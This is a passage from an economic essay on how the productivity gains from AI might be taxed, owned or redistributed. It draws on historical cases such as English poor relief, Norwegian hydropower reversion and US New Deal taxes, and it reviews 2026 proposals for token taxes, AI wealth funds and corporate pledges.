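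Very wide consumer access therefore only partly meets the historical condition. It removes the kind of price barrier that kept most Kenyan households off the grid, at least for people already online, but it doesn't supply the equivalent of irrigation or a market for milk. A shopkeeper with a free chatbot may still lack credit and customers. In the Kenyan trial of AI business advice, struggling firms ended up doing worse.

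Private use can still be valuable, as electric light and running water were. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Help with homework or a medical question can improve a poor family's life without raising its income. This benefit would count as consumer surplus but would not help the family pass the absolute test.

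Public programmes have so far concentrated on computing power. The United States began a pilot scheme in 2024 to give researchers access to it, and the European Union is building shared AI computing centres. India offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips for about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour. These schemes resemble public plant breeding, and they could pay for models in neglected languages that private developers would not find profitable to build. They do little for clerks or farmers who need to learn how to use a model.

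Estonia has come closer to an extension service. In September 2025 it began giving about 20,000 secondary-school students AI tools for learning, and it also trained their teachers. The students will enter work knowing how to use AI, but a 50-year-old office worker would need an employer or an adult-education programme to provide the same training.

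## The state: taxes, public ownership and transfers

A government can take part of a productivity gain by taxing the people who receive it, or by owning something scarce that the technology needs. It can also insure the people who lose. Nobody did this for California's tomato pickers. Taxes and public shareholdings help those who lose only if the government passes the money on to them, and taking too much of the gain may deter owners from investing.

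### Poor relief in industrializing Britain

From 1601, English law required each parish to support its poor through a tax on local property. Lawmakers were thinking of bad harvests, but Vickers and Ziebarth point out that the system ended up supporting people who had lost their work to machines.

Poor relief could top up wages as well as replace them. In 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire drew up a scale of minimum incomes, and many southern parishes adopted similar scales. When a standard loaf cost 1 shilling, the scale allowed a man 3 shillings a week, plus 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and children. The sums rose with the price of bread. A couple with two children was therefore allowed 7 shillings and 6 pence, and if the father earned 6 shillings, the parish paid the remaining 1 shilling and 6 pence.

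About 11% of people in England and Wales received poor relief in 1802–03, at a cost of roughly 2% of national income. Spending per recipient was nearly a fifth of the average person's income. Spending was highest in the farming south, at about 19 shillings a head in Sussex in 1831 compared with less than 5 in Lancashire. Many southern families had lost their earnings from hand spinning to northern machines, so relief reached some of the people hurt by mechanization. But local farmers and householders paid for it, not the mill owners who had taken the trade. Employers also received some of the benefit. George Boyer argued in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990) that farmers who controlled their parishes used relief to keep labourers nearby through the winter, partly at other taxpayers' expense.

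Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo thought poor relief discouraged work and encouraged large families. In 1834 Parliament grouped parishes into larger unions under a national commission, which tried to stop cash payments to able-bodied men and offer them only the workhouse. Conditions there were meant to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending fell from £6.3 million in 1834 to £4.0 million in 1837, shortly before the handloom trade collapsed. Many northern unions kept paying relief to people in their own homes, because no workhouse could hold a whole town's unemployed in a slump.

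If Malthus and Ricardo had been right that poor relief reduced output, the 1834 cuts should have raised output most in the parishes that had been most generous. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page looked for such gains in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2019) and found none. The old system therefore seems to have done little to reduce work or investment, and the 1834 law mainly moved money from poor families to people who paid property taxes.

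### Norwegian waterfalls

In the early twentieth century, Norway's scarce asset was its waterfalls, which could generate cheap electricity for making fertilizer and metals. By 1906, foreigners owned about three-quarters of the developed waterfalls. Parliament passed emergency restrictions that year and a permanent concession law in 1909, which it revised in 1917. Private companies needed a licence to buy a large waterfall. Under the 1909 law, the licence lasted 60 to 80 years, after which the state took ownership of the waterfall, dam and power station without compensation. Licence holders also had to pay annual fees and supply some power locally. Municipal owners did not have to give up their plants.

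Losing a plant after 60 years matters little to an investor deciding whether to build it. If the investor discounts future income at 6% a year, income after year 60 makes up only 3% of the total value. The state gets a working power station at the end of the 60 years without giving anything up. The rule does more harm near the end of a licence. At the same discount rate, an improvement that costs 10 and earns 1 a year is worth about 16 to an owner with 60 years left, but only about 7 to an owner with ten.

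It is hard to tell how much investment the law deterred, because the First World War and the slump of the 1920s soon disrupted capital markets. The large fertilizer works at Rjukan went ahead, but its founder had bought the waterfall in 1903, before the restrictions. Municipalities built much of the later capacity.

The law clearly changed who owned the plants. Public bodies now own about 90% of Norwegian hydropower capacity. In 2007 a European court ruled that reversion discriminated against private owners, and Norway responded by reserving new licences for companies that were at least two-thirds publicly owned. When the licence for its Røldal-Suldal plants was about to expire at the end of 2022, the industrial company Norsk Hydro merged them into a joint venture with the publicly owned Lyse and kept only about a quarter of it. A labourer in 1910 gained nothing from reversion because the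 first plants would not change hands for decades, but local power and licence fees arrived much sooner.

### American taxes and social insurance

The United States raised its top income tax rate from 25% in 1931 to 63% in 1932, 79% in 1936 and 94% in 1944. Only about 4 million Americans owed any income tax in 1939. During World War II, Congress extended the tax to most workers, and by 1945 about 43 million people owed it.

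The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. Workers and employers each paid 1% of the first $3,000 of wages towards the pensions, so someone who earned $3,000 and someone who earned $300,000 both paid $30. The law left out farm and domestic workers. A sharecropper displaced by a tractor in 1938 could therefore claim neither benefit, while a factory worker who lost a job might get unemployment pay.

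The richest tenth's share of US income fell from about 45% in 1940 to about 33% in 1944, according to Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez's *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (2003). These figures measure income before tax, so higher tax rates can't have caused the fall directly. Wage controls, scarce labour and unions better explain such a sudden change. Piketty and Saez suggest that high taxes later kept inequality from rising again by making it harder to build large fortunes.

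Gary Engelhardt and Jonathan Gruber estimated in *Social Security and the Evolution of Elderly Poverty* (2004) that more generous Social Security pensions could account for the whole fall in poverty among older Americans between 1967 and 2000. After creating the pensions, Congress added benefits for people with permanent disabilities. Vickers and Ziebarth describe the growth of that programme as one of the most important American responses to the loss of factory jobs.

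Studies differ on how much higher taxes discourage investment and innovation. In *The Incentive Effects of Marginal Tax Rates* (2014), Christina Romer and David Romer studied the large tax changes between the wars. They found some sign that higher rates reduced the number of new businesses, but no important effect on other measures of investment. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022), Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues compared American states and found that higher taxes reduced patenting. Inventors moving to other states explained only part of the reduction.

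### Why growth may not balance the budget

Most tax systems rely on wages. According to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. In the European Union, the average tax rate is 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income, so governments lose about €17 in tax when €100 moves from wages to profits.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, ask whether faster growth would make up for this. Their model divides the economy into a market sector and public services such as schools and hospitals, which taxes pay for. Machines start with 54% of the tasks in the market sector and 22% in public services. AI raises both figures, and each newly automated task is at first 20% cheaper than before. With tax rates unchanged, and everything measured as a share of the value of output,

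change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour's share

0.174 is the difference between the two tax rates. The other number is more than 1 because money spent on public services instead of in shops is also not subject to consumption tax.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all market tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. The economy grows by 12% and wages by 2.8%, but labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit. Higher wages also make hospitals and schools relatively slightly more expensive because they employ many people, which adds another 0.09 points. The deficit rises by almost 0.9% of output even though tax receipts grow. The table gives the change in percentage points for this and other cases.

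| Scenario | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Public services automate as fast as the market sector | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| Twice as much automation in both sectors | +1.77 | −3.11 |
| Main scenario, but the capital stock can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |

The right-hand column is less encouraging than it looks, because it assumes that people whose private consumption rises by 17% will be content with no extra health care or teaching. In the main scenario, public services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Automating public services faster doesn't solve the problem, because the additional income goes to lightly taxed capital.

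These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work. Unemployment would make the deficit larger. The figures also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If these benefits rose only with prices, their share of output would fall by about 2 points, more than enough to offset the increase of 0.87 points, but pensioners would miss out on the growth.

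### Higher taxes on capital

An obvious response is to tax profits more. Whether this discourages investment, which is the main objection, depends on what companies can deduct. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and a company can deduct the full cost of a machine at once. A machine that costs 100 then costs the company only 70 after tax. If it brings in 110, the company keeps 77, a return of 10%, the same as without the tax. If scarcity lets the company earn 200, the government gives up 30 at the start and collects 60 later. With a full deduction, the tax therefore takes a share of rents without discouraging ordinary investment.

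Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing rents in roughly this way, along with more reliance on consumption taxes. They oppose taxes on robots or computing equipment, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis. It is hard to separate rent from the reward for taking a risk. Anthropic lost about $8 billion in 2025, and a tax on its later profits that gave no credit for those losses would discourage similar risky investments.

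Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue for higher capital taxes in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that the effective tax rate in America was more than 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. With that gap, a machine could be cheaper for an employer than a worker even if it did the job slightly worse. American policy has since moved further towards favouring equipment. A 2025 law made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent, and more than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Ramzanali argues that such tax breaks partly fund the AI boom.

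Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting the tax benefits for new data centres and adding a special tax to help affected workers and communities. Gordon and Patel criticise lawmakers in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* for choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. The right tax depends on its purpose. A charge on electricity could compensate a data centre's neighbours for higher bills, but it would be a poor replacement for lost income tax, since a very profitable model might use little power.

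### Token taxes

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose setting it at a percentage of the price, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, the tax office would apply a standard figure for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to stop oil companies understating their sales. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably check the number of tokens or apply a standard figure.

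The most detailed American version is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would create jobs in house building, child care and similar work. A company that runs an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*). It would be hard to prove that an employer had done this if it cut those costs by no longer hiring.

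At these rates the tax would raise little at first. Three percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $0.5 billion, or $2 billion over a year. American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year, so if 1% of them disappeared, the government would lose about $30 billion at a tax rate of 25%. The tax would cover that loss only if AI companies' sales reached about a trillion dollars a year.

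The tax base is also hard to define. Leahey (2026) points out that a bill by Senator Mark Kelly would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, while a page of legal advice that took a model an hour to work out might count as one. A fixed charge per token would become a heavier tax as prices fell. If it started at 10% of the price and the price then fell by 90%, the tax would equal the price.

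Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax final consumers but not businesses, so that the tax doesn't build up through each stage of production. This is standard advice for consumption taxes, but under it an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI would be exempt, while a student who asks AI for help with an essay would be taxed. Such a tax can raise revenue without slowing investment, but it can't remove employers' incentive to replace people. Casar's bill would reduce that incentive by taxing business use, but it would also make useful AI more expensive. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, would reform general consumption taxes and unemployment insurance instead of creating special AI taxes.

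### Public funds and company pledges

A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of citizens, so its income from AI depends on how well AI companies do. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would make companies give the government newly issued shares until it owned half of each company. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million of receipts from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots, although Osmonbekov describes it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Each year the fund could pay out up to 5% of its value, in cash to Americans or through services such as health care.

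At Anthropic's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, the government's half would be worth $875 billion, and a 5% payout would come to about $130 for each American. It isn't clear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and a company losing money has no profits to distribute.

The bill would also discourage companies from selling new shares to raise money, because they would have to give the government an equal number free. Suppose a company sells shares for $10 billion to build a data centre. The government gets half of the data centre's value without paying for any of it, so the existing private owners gain only if it is worth more than $20 billion. A profits tax with full deductions avoids this because the government bears part of the cost.

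AI companies have suggested much smaller stakes. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI companies might give American public funds 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If Anthropic did so, the same 5% payout rule would produce about $13 per American. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it in grants Intel had already been promised. It has no general programme for taking stakes in AI companies, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the AI tax or fund bills described here. State pension funds were likely to profit from Anthropic's share sale well before any new public fund existed (Hornstein, *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*).

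Companies can also promise to give money away. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI developers commit early to donating part of any extreme profits. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and much higher rates above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so even Nvidia, with profits running at some $260 billion a year, would owe only about $1.4 billion. The clause insures against one company becoming vastly richer than any today, and would raise almost no money before then.

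Anthropic's pledge, by contrast, doesn't depend on extreme profits. In October 2026 the company said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the first-day share price, that stake would be worth nearly $90 billion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund would sit inside the company and might support charities or particular groups of people, but that Anthropic had not settled who would benefit. A displaced clerk who is refused unemployment pay they are legally entitled to can appeal, but they would have no claim on this fund.

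### Countries that use AI but own little of it

Most governments can tax little of the profit that AI companies make from their citizens. Under ordinary tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. When someone in Nairobi buys a chatbot subscription from an American company, Kenya can charge value-added tax on the sale, but any profit is normally taxable elsewhere.

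Governments tried to change this through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. A 2021 plan would have let countries where the largest multinationals sold their products tax a quarter of their profits above 10% of sales. If a company made a profit of 40 on sales of 100, those countries would have shared the right to tax 7.5. The treaty never came into force, and it would have raised nothing from a developer that was still losing money. A separate agreement set a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from its main provisions.

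Several countries tax digital companies' sales instead. Kenya, for example, introduced a rule at the end of 2024 that treats 10% of a foreign digital company's local sales as profit and taxes it at 30%, which amounts to 3% of sales. The United States has threatened tariffs in response to such taxes, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries could resist this pressure better together, citing the European Union's success in regulating American technology companies.

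They also present token taxes as a way for poorer countries to share in AI's gains, because the user's government would collect the money. But a developer that can sell its computing capacity anywhere has little reason to cut its price in one small country to offset the tax. In the supply-and-demand formula for rice, such a market has a very high elasticity of supply, so buyers bear nearly all of any tax. Kenya, for example, would collect the money mostly from Kenyans. A large market like the European Union could shift more of the burden to the developer.

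Foreign ownership makes the fiscal problem much worse in Bastani and colleagues' model. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, and only their home countries tax it, the European deficit rises by 2.9% of output instead of 0.87%, and freezing public services no longer prevents an increase. If European governments could tax the new capital where companies use it, the deficit would rise by 0.8% of output, or 0.2% with services frozen. That could work for a robot in a German factory, but the German tax office can't reach a model that runs on chips in Texas.

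A government can also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including a large holding in Nvidia. Such shares work as insurance, since they should do well if AI reduces revenue from wage taxes. Buying them at the market price isn't redistribution, because it takes nothing from other shareholders. Few poor countries have the money to buy many shares.

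Countries that export office work are the most exposed. The Philippines employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and similar services, largely for American clients. If those clients switch to AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them. A token tax wouldn't help, because the users would be in the United States. The Philippine government would be in a similar position to the Sussex parishes that supported former hand spinners while the profits from spinning went to Lancashire.
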